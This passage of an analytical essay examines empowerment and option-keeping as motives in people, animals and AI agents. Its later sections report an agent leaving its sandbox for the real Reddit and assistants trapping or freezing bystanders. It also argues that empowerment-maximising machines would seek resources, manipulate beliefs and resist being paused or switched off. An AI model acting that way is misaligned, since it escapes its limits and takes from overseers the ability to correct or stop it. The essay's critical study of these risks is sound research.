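An agent could work out for itself which options are alike by comparing where they lead. *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) presents a method that groups sequences of actions by how similar their possible futures are. Over a week, such a method would group two seats on the same flight together but separate a flight to Rome from one to Tokyo. This is a promising answer to the objection about trivial options, because nobody has to supply a list of similarities. However, the grouping depends on the time horizon, since the flights to Rome and Tokyo are much the same during the first minute on the runway.

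Anthony calls the effect of too short a horizon "blindness". For example, an agent might choose between two doors, each leading to a room with four exits. The exits behind the first door lead to four pits, while those behind the second lead to four more rooms, each with four exits of its own. With a one-step horizon, both rooms have 2 bits of empowerment. With a two-step horizon, the first still has 2 bits, while the second has 4.

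Too long a horizon causes what Anthony calls "boredom", in which different states have the same empowerment. This happens in the hundred-square maze that Klyubin and colleagues studied:

| Horizon | Squares within reach from the worst and best positions |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 2 to 5 |
| 2 steps | 3 to 13 |
| 5 steps | 11 to 46 |
| 10 steps | About 23 to 85 |
| Long enough to cross the whole maze | 100 from everywhere |

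With the longest horizon, every square has $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The same happens in any predictable world where the agent can stay still and reach every state from every other. Only changes it can't reverse, such as falling into a pit, continue to matter.

Both problems can occur in the same world. Anthony calculated empowerment in a network of 400,000 points, a few of which had very many connections. Two-step empowerment barely distinguished the poorly connected points from one another, while seven-step empowerment barely distinguished the well-connected ones.

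Anthony and his co-authors suggest that an agent in an unfamiliar world should begin with the shortest horizon and lengthen it only if it finds nothing it can influence. In the maze, this agent would stop at one step because it can already move to other squares, so it would not look far enough ahead to find out which squares are central.

Anthony accepts that a suitable horizon is hard to choose in advance, even for someone who knows the agent's body and world, and that the horizon should change with the agent's task. The second point is an important concession because empowerment is supposed to guide agents that have no task.

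Under the maximum occupancy principle, an agent adds up entropy at every step, so its starting state still matters however far ahead it looks. If it starts in a dead end, it has fewer choices on the way out, which lowers its total. But somebody still has to choose the discount factor.

### Can bodies or physics fix the description?

Klyubin and colleagues adopt the psychologist James Gibson's view that animals perceive places in terms of what they can do there, so an animal's body determines how to describe its world. Anthony adds that evolution has selected the sensors and limbs a successful animal needs, so its body also indicates which places it should prefer. For example, a biologist who had never seen a live gecko could infer from a gecko's adhesive feet that it climbs walls.

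This is a good answer to premise 3 for animals, since nobody has to design the description. It also means that natural selection has partly taken the place of a goal, by giving animals senses that detect what mattered to their ancestors' survival and reproduction.

But a body does not determine which detectable differences matter. Someone with a pack of cards can arrange them in any order and can see the difference between any two orders, which gives them about 226 bits of empowerment over a few minutes. Choosing whether to sign a marriage contract adds 1 bit over the same period. An agent with human eyes and hands that maximised empowerment over those minutes would therefore give up the contract to keep the cards. The marriage would have larger effects over several years, but the body does not determine how far ahead the agent should look.

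Physics has a standard way to measure volumes of positions and momenta, which Wissner-Gross and Freer could use as their reference measure. In a real room, however, nearly all the variety would come from the motion of air molecules and other microscopic particles. Their simulations avoided this problem by including only a few objects.

A robot's designer chooses its sensors. An empowerment-seeking vacuum cleaner would need a dirt sensor to have any reason to stay near dirt that it could move. Even with one, it would have no reason to prefer a clean floor, and might prefer a pile of dirt that it could push around. So in empowerment, the description determines which differences count, but it doesn't rank the results as a full set of goals would.

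### Descriptions in utility theory

Defenders of these principles can reply that expected utility theory also needs a description of outcomes. If a model treats getting damp and getting soaked as the same outcome, a walker who relies on it may wrongly leave their umbrella at home.

That is true, but the two approaches respond differently to extra detail. Dividing room C's end state into 1,024 equally likely patterns, each with a utility of 10, leaves its expected utility unchanged at 1,024 × 1/1,024 × 10 = 10. Utility theory also provides a test for when to stop dividing outcomes, since two results need separate descriptions only if the agent might prefer one to the other. Entropy has no such test, because it also counts differences that the agent does not care about.

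The same is true of time horizons. Someone calculating expected utility should ideally include everything the agent cares about, however far in the future, and stops earlier only for lack of time or knowledge. In the maze, by contrast, empowerment eventually becomes useless for choosing between squares as the horizon gets longer.

Utility theorists can ignore irrelevant detail only because someone has already specified what the agent prefers. The principles of maximising future options or entropy were meant to make that specification unnecessary.

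## Whether people and animals keep their options open

A theory based on options could describe what living things do, even if it cannot establish what they should want. Salge and colleagues' behavioural empowerment hypothesis is that evolved creatures "in absence of specific goals behave as if they were maximising their empowerment". A hungry animal that heads for food does not contradict this hypothesis, because it has a specific goal.

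The condition about goals makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can explain any failure by supposing that the organism had a hidden goal. Salge and colleagues accept that the general statement may not suit experiments, and suggest applying it to particular situations. A fair test would specify in advance what goals the organism has, what it can sense and do, and how far ahead it looks. The hypothesis would then lose support if an organism that knew its surroundings and had no relevant goal regularly moved to places where it had less control, or if a simpler rule, such as "approach whatever is new", predicted behaviour better.

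Salge and colleagues also expect that the states people say they prefer will be high in empowerment, noting that people would rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than imprisoned. But wealth, health and freedom help people get almost anything they want, so expected utility theory predicts the same preferences. Researchers need experiments that separate the two explanations.

### Exploring without a score

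The largest study, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game that offers no external rewards. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to discover new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. The game has 720 elements, and only about one in 75 of the possible combinations works. Players made an average of 158 attempts and ended with 51 elements.

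Some elements are much more useful than others. Combining "human" with other elements can produce 83 new ones, while "alien" leads only to "UFO". Brändle and colleagues use the number of new elements that an element can produce as its empowerment. Using a count instead of a channel capacity is a reasonable simplification in a game where each combination always gives the same result.

Players cannot see these numbers, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate them from the meanings of the elements' names and part of the game's rules. They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. Estimated empowerment predicted the players' choices with a regression coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements the player had seldom used. Players were also more likely to continue after discovering elements with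 high empowerment, while recent successes by themselves made them more likely to stop.

Players may have simply chosen combinations they expected to work. To check this, the researchers compared successful combinations only with each other, and did the same for failures. The coefficient for empowerment was then 0.08, and another method of controlling for success gave 0.12. These analyses calculated empowerment differently from the main one, so the coefficients are not strictly comparable, but expected success may account for much of the original effect.

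Brändle and colleagues also recruited 97 people to play a smaller version of the game, and 98 to play the same version with scrambled pictures and meaningless names. Empowerment predicted choices when the names were meaningful (0.30) but not when they were meaningless (−0.05). This fits the hypothesis, because people cannot seek options they cannot foresee. But removing the meanings also removed any interest players had in the elements themselves, and players may simply find "human" more interesting to experiment with than "alien".

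A larger problem is that discovering elements is an obvious goal in this game. Someone who wants to discover as many as possible should value an element that leads to 83 others. In the smaller versions, the researchers paid people for new elements. The study is good evidence that people think about what an element will let them make later, but it cannot show that they value those possibilities apart from the discoveries they lead to. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that players may also set themselves goals, such as making a solar cell.

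Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, used a more varied game, *Crafter*, in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes, with no visible score or set objective. Adults who reached more milestones, such as making a pickaxe, also had higher entropy (the variety of situations they visited), information gain and empowerment. Among children, progress was linked to entropy and empowerment but not reliably to information gain. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children try many actions that do nothing because they know less about what is likely to work. Brändle, Kessler and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, raise a similar possibility about children who play *Little Alchemy*.

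The link with empowerment comes partly from how Lidayan and colleagues measured empowerment. They estimated each player's control from the results that player had seen, treated the results of untried actions as unpredictable, and added up the scores for all situations. A player who tried more things would therefore tend to score higher, whatever their motive.

The players may also have had specific goals. The researchers analysed what ten of the children said to themselves as they played, and those who more often stated goals, such as "I need meat!", made more progress (a correlation of 0.80). The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that people without an assigned goal may soon adopt one, in which case the hypothesis makes no prediction about them.

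*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites research in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment. However, controls that didn't work would probably frustrate anyone with a task to do, whether or not they valued control for its own sake.

### Paying to keep doors open

*Keeping Doors Open* (Shin and Ariely, 2004) reports experiments in which people gave up money to stop options from disappearing. Players saw three doors on a screen, each leading to a room. Every click inside a room paid a random amount, usually a few cents. Moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. For some players, all the doors stayed available. For the others, a door shrank each time they clicked elsewhere and vanished after 15 such clicks, unless they clicked on it to restore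 its size.

In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and every room paid an average of 3 cents. Players switched rooms 16.7 times on average when doors could vanish, losing 14% of their possible earnings by switching, and 7.5 times when doors could not vanish, losing 8%. Shin and Ariely accept that this does not show irrationality, because players had to visit the rooms to find out what they paid. Until they knew, a door had the ordinary option value that Kreps's theory describes.

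In the second experiment, with 105 people, some players had a practice round and others were told that all three rooms paid the same on average. Both groups switched less than players who had neither, but the threat of losing doors increased switching by a similar amount in all groups. Some players moved to another room, clicked once and came straight back, which used three clicks to get one payment. They did this more often when doors could vanish.

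In the third experiment, some of the 86 players paid an extra 3 cents per switch. Players threatened with losing doors still switched more than those who were not, averaging 13.3 switches against 5.4. Shin and Ariely say that the charge doubled the cost of switching, but their table of payments shows an average of 10 cents per click in this experiment. At that rate, the charge would have raised the cost by only 30%.

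The fourth experiment is the most useful for testing whether people want options. Its 91 players had rooms that paid different averages, and some of them could bring back a vanished door, either free or for a fee:

| What happened to neglected doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| They stayed available | 6.1 |
| They vanished permanently | 12.8 |
| They vanished, but players could restore them free | 10.4 |
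| They vanished, but players could restore them for 6 cents | 13.0 |
| They vanished, but players could restore them for 30 cents | 12.1 |

A player who can restore any door for free always has three rooms to choose from, which is 1.58 bits of empowerment over where to go next. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore have no more reason to switch rooms than if the doors had stayed open, but people switched significantly more when doors could disappear. Shin and Ariely conclude that people disliked seeing options disappear, rather than wanting the flexibility the options gave them.

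That conclusion is plausible, though the conditions averaged fewer than 20 people each, and some participants may not have trusted the restore button or thought about it in advance. *When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009) adapted the game to study how variability affects people's efforts to keep options viable. The more a room's payments vary, the more visits a player needs to judge whether the room is worth keeping.

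### Choosing between identical outcomes

A more direct test offers an extra option that cannot improve the outcome. In such experiments, a pigeon chooses between a situation with two working keys and one with a single key, and gets food at the same rate in both. Shin and Ariely cite a 1975 study by Charles Catania as evidence that pigeons prefer flexibility. They also cite Jack Brehm's 1956 work as evidence that people will sacrifice some enjoyment for more freedom of choice. But Brehm studied how people's ratings of items changed after they had chosen between them, which does not test that claim.

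A preference for two keys would fit the maximum occupancy principle better than empowerment. Choosing between two keys at random gives a pigeon 1 bit of action entropy per peck. But if both keys bring the same food, the pigeon has no empowerment over the food, just as the hundred identical buttons in room C gave none. It has some empowerment only if we also count its ability to see which key it pecked.

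The pigeon may also be following an inherited rule that two sources of food are safer than one, because either might fail. The rule would have helped its ancestors survive, even if it is useless in the laboratory. An experimenter could test this explanation by comparing two keys that give the same food with two that also each make a different harmless sound. A bird that wanted insurance should value both pairs equally, while one that wanted control over results should prefer the pair with different sounds.

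### Flocks and explanations

Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, applied the idea of keeping options open to groups. Each simulated agent sees its neighbours through a simple retina. It works out which views it could have after different sequences of moves, then chooses the move that leaves it the most distinct future views. An agent far from the others would see much the same empty view whichever way it turned, so it has a reason to stay near them. The agents stay together, line up and avoid collisions without being programmed to.

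These simulations reproduce the main features of a flock, which shows that maximising future views could cause flocking. They do not show that it does so in birds, because if another model produces the same flock, the flock is not evidence for one model over the other. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that Craig Reynolds had already produced realistic flocking from a few local rules in 1987.

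The 2026 paper also found that the exact objective matters. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the group split into bands moving in opposite directions instead of forming a single flock. The objective may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two models also differed in other ways, including how the agents moved and what they sensed. Even so, the idea that animals keep their options open is too vague to predict flocking.

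A better test would use situations where the rival models make different predictions. For example, researchers could block part of a bird's view without changing how far it is from its neighbours. A model based on future views should predict a specific change in the bird's movements, while a model based only on distances should predict none.

### Cannell and Byrnes on human motives

Jacob Cannell, who wants to build AI that empowers people, argues that a general drive for empowerment and curiosity produces most human motivation. On his account, an infant starts out unable to control its limbs and learns to do so because it wants control. It then discovers that its parents' beliefs and wishes affect what happens to it, so it tries to influence those as well. Cannell thinks the desire for social status grows out of this, without a separate innate drive.

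Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and brain-like learning, replies in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* that people have many specific innate drives. He agrees that someone deliberately trying to gain power would stay healthy, make friends, seek status and save money, as people do. But infants cannot calculate which actions will give them more options years later, so Byrnes thinks evolution gave people simpler drives that tend to protect their options, such as a fear of heights. Other motives come from experience. People like money, for example, because they have used it to get other things they like.

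Byrnes also doubts that calling these drives approximations to empowerment explains much. Fear of heights prevents fatal falls, so we could equally call it an approximation to reproductive success. This is a good objection to using empowerment as a label for known drives. It is weaker against Cannell's claim that a single learning signal in the brain takes the place of many separate drives.

Cannell and Byrnes disagree partly over degree, since Cannell makes an exception for sex and Byrnes accepts that people learn many useful habits. They differ more clearly over newborns. Byrnes points out that young bats flap their arms constantly and human babies do not, although flapping is of no immediate use to either, and he takes this as evidence of specific drives. Cannell answers that a general drive for control would produce different movements in differently shaped bodies, and that bats may also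 inherit a tendency to flap that they then improve by learning.

### Telling a basic drive from a learned habit

Byrnes suggests several kinds of evidence for an innate drive. One is behaviour that appears before an animal could have learned it, such as young mice running from a bird-like shape the first time they see one. Another is behaviour with benefits too distant for the animal to learn from, such as play-fighting that prepares it for adult fights. Cannell replies that the purpose of a general drive for empowerment is to secure distant benefits, so play-fighting does not settle their dispute.

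Byrnes also cites differences between people in how much they care about status, which he believes are partly genetic. This evidence is weak, because genes could affect status-seeking indirectly. As Cannell notes, they might change how strongly a child values curiosity compared with control. Stronger evidence would come from changing what an animal's actions can do:

| Observation | General drive for control | Specific innate drive | Learned habit |
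|---|---|---|---|
| An inexperienced animal performs the behaviour at the first opportunity | Not expected | Expected | Not expected |
| The animal takes up an unfamiliar action that gives it control but no other benefit | Expected | Not expected | Not expected |
| The animal continues after the behaviour stops giving it any control | Not expected for long | Expected | Expected for a while |

The second observation would support Cannell most directly, but only if the animal had not already learned that control tends to bring food or comfort. Experimenters could reduce this problem by testing very young animals in pairs. One animal's movements would switch a light on and off, and the other would see the same light at the same times without controlling it. If the first animal kept making the movements that worked the light, while the second showed no similar change, novelty alone could not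 explain the difference. The experimenters could then disconnect the light to see whether the movements faded.

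## Empowerment in artificial agents

Engineers choose what a machine maximises, so they do not have to guess what drives it. Some researchers use empowerment to measure how capable an artificial agent is, and others make it the goal of machines that assist people. Most still use some form of utility, such as task success or people's preferences, to judge whether the method worked.

### Measuring what a language model controls

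A language-model agent reads a description of its situation, chooses an action such as clicking a link, reads the result and repeats. Developers usually test such agents by setting tasks and counting successes, which is laborious and covers only the goals somebody thought of. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) propose measuring empowerment from records of the agent's behaviour instead.

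They do not use channel capacity. Their "effective empowerment" is the control that the agent actually exercises under its own policy, averaged over the states it visits:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(A_t;S_*\,|\,s_t)\big]$$

Here $S_*$ is a state the agent reaches a random number of steps later, with nearer states more likely.

The difference between effective empowerment and channel capacity matters when an agent lacks knowledge or skill. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell points out that anyone could, in principle, type a string of characters that would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts typing that string as an option even though nobody could find it, while effective empowerment counts only what the agent manages to do.

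Even a capable agent scores zero if it always does the same thing, so Song and colleagues use varied goals to produce varied behaviour. Their estimator does not take these goals as input, but someone still has to set them.

Text creates another difficulty, because "the agent is at (2,1)" and "the agent stands at x=2, y=1" describe the same state. Song and colleagues' program, EELMA, converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then learns to pick out the observation that really came later from a batch that includes observations from other runs. The program does this once with the current observation alone and once with the action as well. The difference between the two scores estimates

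$$\log\frac{P(o_*|o,a)}{P(o_*|o)}$$

where $o$ is the current observation, $a$ the action and $o_*$ the later observation. Suppose an agent follows one of four links at random, and each leads to its own page. Knowing the link raises the probability of the correct page from 1/4 to 1, so the estimate should be $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on a small grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving discs between rods. In both, they could also calculate effective empowerment directly by counting what followed each action. The two methods ranked states similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When another language model reworded the grid observations, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 bits for EELMA.

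When agents could not reason step by step before acting, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The available moves were the same, so channel capacity would not have changed.

### Does it track success?

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a link with success, adapted from work by Vivek Myers and colleagues in 2024. Suppose that rewards are spread evenly over states, that the agent can reach every state, and that it follows a softmax rule. As the discount factor approaches 1,

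$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(\pi)}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J(\pi)$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and $J$ is the agent's expected return averaged over possible goals. So the argument for empowerment is that it reflects average utility, much as in Turner and colleagues' definition of power. $J$ also includes a bonus for random action, so high empowerment does not strictly guarantee high reward.

The more realistic test used WebArena, a set of sandboxed websites. Song and colleagues compared four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B), all now well behind the best available. They measured performance by discounted reward, which gives less credit for successes that take more steps. In three of the four kinds of website, the rank correlation between empowerment and discounted reward was 0.83 to 0.94. There was no clear relationship on the shopping site, perhaps because those tasks depended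 on reasoning about prices rather than on reaching the right page.

The discounting affects this result. Across all four sites, o3 completed 99 of 655 tasks and GPT-4o completed 92, but o3 had lower empowerment on every site. On the copy of Reddit, o3 completed 17% of tasks and GPT-4o mini only 5%, yet GPT-4o mini had slightly higher empowerment (0.42 bits against 0.39). The measure seems to track efficient navigation better than eventual success.

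An agent can also raise its estimated empowerment by controlling things irrelevant to its task. Qwen left the sandbox in about 40% of its Reddit runs, mostly for the real Reddit, which raised its estimated empowerment while it failed its tasks. In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service test, smaller models had higher estimated empowerment than larger ones because they invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. All the models passed only 3–7% of those tasks. In the airline part, where they passed 28–34%, estimated empowerment rose with model size.

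Even so, empowerment did better than measures that only count variety:

| Measure | Correlation with discounted reward, WebArena | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of visited states | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |

These figures pool the different sites or domains, and the last column has only six data points. They are still consistent with the idea, drawn from the three rooms, that varied behaviour is a poor sign of control.

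Song and colleagues also looked for moments when an agent gains access to more of its environment. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find and enter a username and password. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing a valid password scored an average of 0.15 bits, and typing an invalid one scored −0.11. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative scores are estimation errors.

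They suggest using the measure to monitor agents for influential actions that nobody listed in advance. However, their published task instructions tell the agent where to find the passwords, so the agent was allowed to log in. The measure can flag an important step, but someone must still decide whether the agent was allowed to take it. The measure can also miss influence that works through other people's beliefs and decisions.

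### Helping people without guessing their goals

An assistant normally tries to work out what a person wants and then bring it about, which goes badly if it guesses wrong. It can instead raise the person's empowerment, so that they are better able to get whatever they want. Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed this in 2020. According to Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Du's team avoided computing channel capacity by measuring how widely a person's final states would vary if they acted at random. Myers and colleagues later used effective empowerment, which a program can learn from examples.

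Those studies mostly used simple grids and video games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a large block that contains one wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make.

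They took existing programs, cut each at a random point, and used a language model to estimate the probability $\hat p$ of the text that followed. They then trained the assistant to suggest the longest continuation, of $i$ tokens (words or fragments of words), that satisfied

$$-\log_2\hat p(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\,|\,\text{text so far})<\eta$$

With $\eta=0.32$, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.5, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.41, so the assistant learns to stop after three tokens.

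The method is linked to empowerment because predictable text carries little information about what the programmer will do later. But it measures only the entropy of the next piece of text, which is an upper limit on that information. A programmer might word a comment in many ways without affecting anything that follows. The comment would then have high entropy but zero empowerment, and the assistant would still stop there. So "stop when unsure" describes the method at least as well as "empower the programmer".

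Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 competition problems, with a language model simulating the programmer. The simulated programmer solved 17.6% of them with an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B, and 7.0% with the best alternative. Then 18 people each tried one of two Python problems, spending 15 minutes with each of two assistants without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

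| | Trained to empower | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). More people also found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant (61%), but that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the other, so they preferred the one that gave them less text. This is good evidence for restraint in a coding assistant, but weaker evidence for empowerment, because the comparison assistant had a fixed length limit. A fairer comparison would use an assistant that also stops when unsure,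 but for reasons unrelated to empowerment.

The study also used $\eta=4$, which allows any continuation with a probability above 1/16. This standard is much looser than the one in the simulations, and it allows continuations that are not obvious.

Ellis and colleagues removed utility from the training by giving the assistant no ratings and no reward for correct programs. They judged the result by whether programs passed their tests and by what people liked. They also describe empowerment as a stand-in for the person's reward function, so they do not claim that people want empowerment instead of results.

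### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham design a machine that would serve many people at once. It does not try to learn what anyone currently wants, because preferences change and behaviour does not fully reveal them. The machine instead considers a wide range of goals that a person might have. The power of person $h$ in state $s$ is

$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that the person would achieve goal $g$ if they had it. Setting $\zeta$ above 1 gives extra weight to goals the person can achieve reliably. With $\zeta=2$, and each of the thirteen end states in the three-room example as a possible goal, a competent person has these amounts of power:

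- In room A they can achieve four goals for certain, so the sum is 4 and their power is 2 bits.
- In room B each of eight goals has a probability of 1/8. The sum is 8 × 1/64 = 1/8, and their power is −3 bits.
- In room C they achieve one goal for certain, so their power is 0 bits.

Empowerment gives B and C the same score, but this measure ranks B below C because its result is unreliable.

The calculation allows for people's limits. The machine models a person as acting partly from habit and partly by a softmax rule that favours actions likely to achieve the goal. It also assumes that the person expects it to do the worst thing it has not promised to avoid. The machine can therefore increase people's power by making commitments, such as labelling its buttons and always responding to them as labelled.

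Heitzig and Potham borrow from welfare economics to combine people's power. In one version, the machine prefers whichever situation has the lower sum of $2^{-W_h}$ over everyone. If Ann and Ben have 1 bit each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If Ann has 4 bits and Ben has none, it is 1/16 + 1 = 1.06. The machine would therefore give each of them a choice of two things rather than give Ann a choice of sixteen and Ben no choice, even though the second option provides twice as many bits in total. It also favours better actions without always taking the best one, to reduce the risk of over-optimising a flawed measure.

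This proposal replaces each person's utility function with a list of possible goals that all count equally. Recovering from an illness counts no more than moving a chair, unless recovery also makes other goals achievable. The designer chooses the list of goals and the weights given to reliability and equality, based on values that may be good but don't come from empowerment.

### Effects on bystanders

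An assistant that gives one person more options may leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in a simulated five-by-five grid, where a user and a bystander each walked to changing goals and an assistant moved boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have.

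Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. Each figure below is the share of 100 random layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant could do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
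| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. Some of these cases are failures to help rather than interference, since an assistant that moved boxes at random might have freed the bystander by accident.

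A supporter of empowerment can answer that the assistant that inferred goals was no safer, and was much worse once it could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise to eliminate. The empowerment assistant's calculations already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so it had less reason to interfere. That explanation depends on how they programmed the empowerment estimate, so a different estimate might remove the advantage.

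Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. The researchers weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that nothing in the theory determines the right weights. Although the assistants pursued empowerment, the researchers measured the cost to the user in goals reached, which is an ordinary reward.

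### When a person wants a result

An assistant that leads someone to room A does not help them if what they want is in room C. Cannell describes this problem in a simulation by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022), where an assistant maximised another agent's choices. The assistant opened doors for the other agent, but when it planned only a short way ahead, it blocked the entrance to a tunnel because the tunnel offered few options, even though the other agent's reward was at the end. With a longer planning horizon, the assistant moved aside.

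Looking further ahead helps if the reward leads to more options later, but not if the person simply wants the reward, as with Cannell's example of a good meal. Song and colleagues similarly point out that one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

The best reply is that an assistant may not know which result the person wants. Suppose one of four results is worth 10 to a person and the others nothing. The person knows which one, but the effort of choosing it reduces its value to them by 1. Offering all four is then worth 9. If the assistant chooses for them and is right with probability $q$, its choice is worth $10q$, so it should choose only if it is more than 90% sure. This supports offering choices to people whose wishes are hard to guess, and it may explain why programmers liked an assistant that stopped early. But the argument relies on utility, and it supports delivering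 the result when the assistant is sure enough of what the person wants.

### Machines that empower themselves

So far the machine has maximised someone else's empowerment. Cannell distinguishes this from a machine that maximises its own, which he calls selfish. Both would predict how the world might develop and estimate an agent's empowerment in each possible future. They would differ only in whose empowerment they estimated. He argues that at least one of these statements must be true:

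1. Seeking power does not help with most goals in realistic environments.
2. A drive for approximate empowerment is not useful to advanced AI.
3. Advanced AI will not learn models of itself and others.
4. The difference between altruistic and selfish AI comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell considers the first three unlikely and so accepts the fourth. He concludes that safe AI "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values". But the list leaves out an altruistic machine that pursues what people want even when that reduces their options. He also recognises that, even if the fourth statement is true, developers would still have to ensure that training produced the altruistic kind of machine.

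A machine that maximises its own empowerment has a direct reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because it can control very little once it is off. Theorems by Turner and colleagues suggest that many other goals would indirectly give it similar reasons. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create "a general power-seeking agent", though they say their own method does not carry this risk. A machine that uses the simplest empowerment formula would lack the reason to avoid being switched off, because the formula treats the agent as if it could always act. Cannell notes that such a formula leaves out the possibility of someone unplugging the machine, but he expects capable systems to correct the mistake.

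Directing the machine towards people's empowerment removes its direct reason to avoid being switched off but leaves an indirect one, because it cannot help anybody once it is off. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which develops an approach very close to Heitzig and Potham's, lists among the approach's possible effects that the machine might manipulate people's beliefs and would sometimes refuse to be paused. It adds that this would happen only when it increased people's combined power, so it is unclear whether it would be undesirable. That defence assumes that the measure of power captures what matters, but people might want to switch the machine off because they doubt that it does. Cannell also concedes that it might be impossible to tell altruistic machines from selfish ones by what they say and do, since power would be useful to both.

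Counting options protects the switch poorly. Suppose a person can achieve any of eight results with the machine's help, and two without it. Being able to switch the machine off adds a ninth result, which raises the person's power from 3 bits to 3.17, but using the switch reduces it to 1 bit. A machine that maximises the person's power would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off, unless an earlier commitment prevented this. A designer could make obedience a fixed rule or give the switch far more weight than other options, but either would be a judgement that some options matter more than others.
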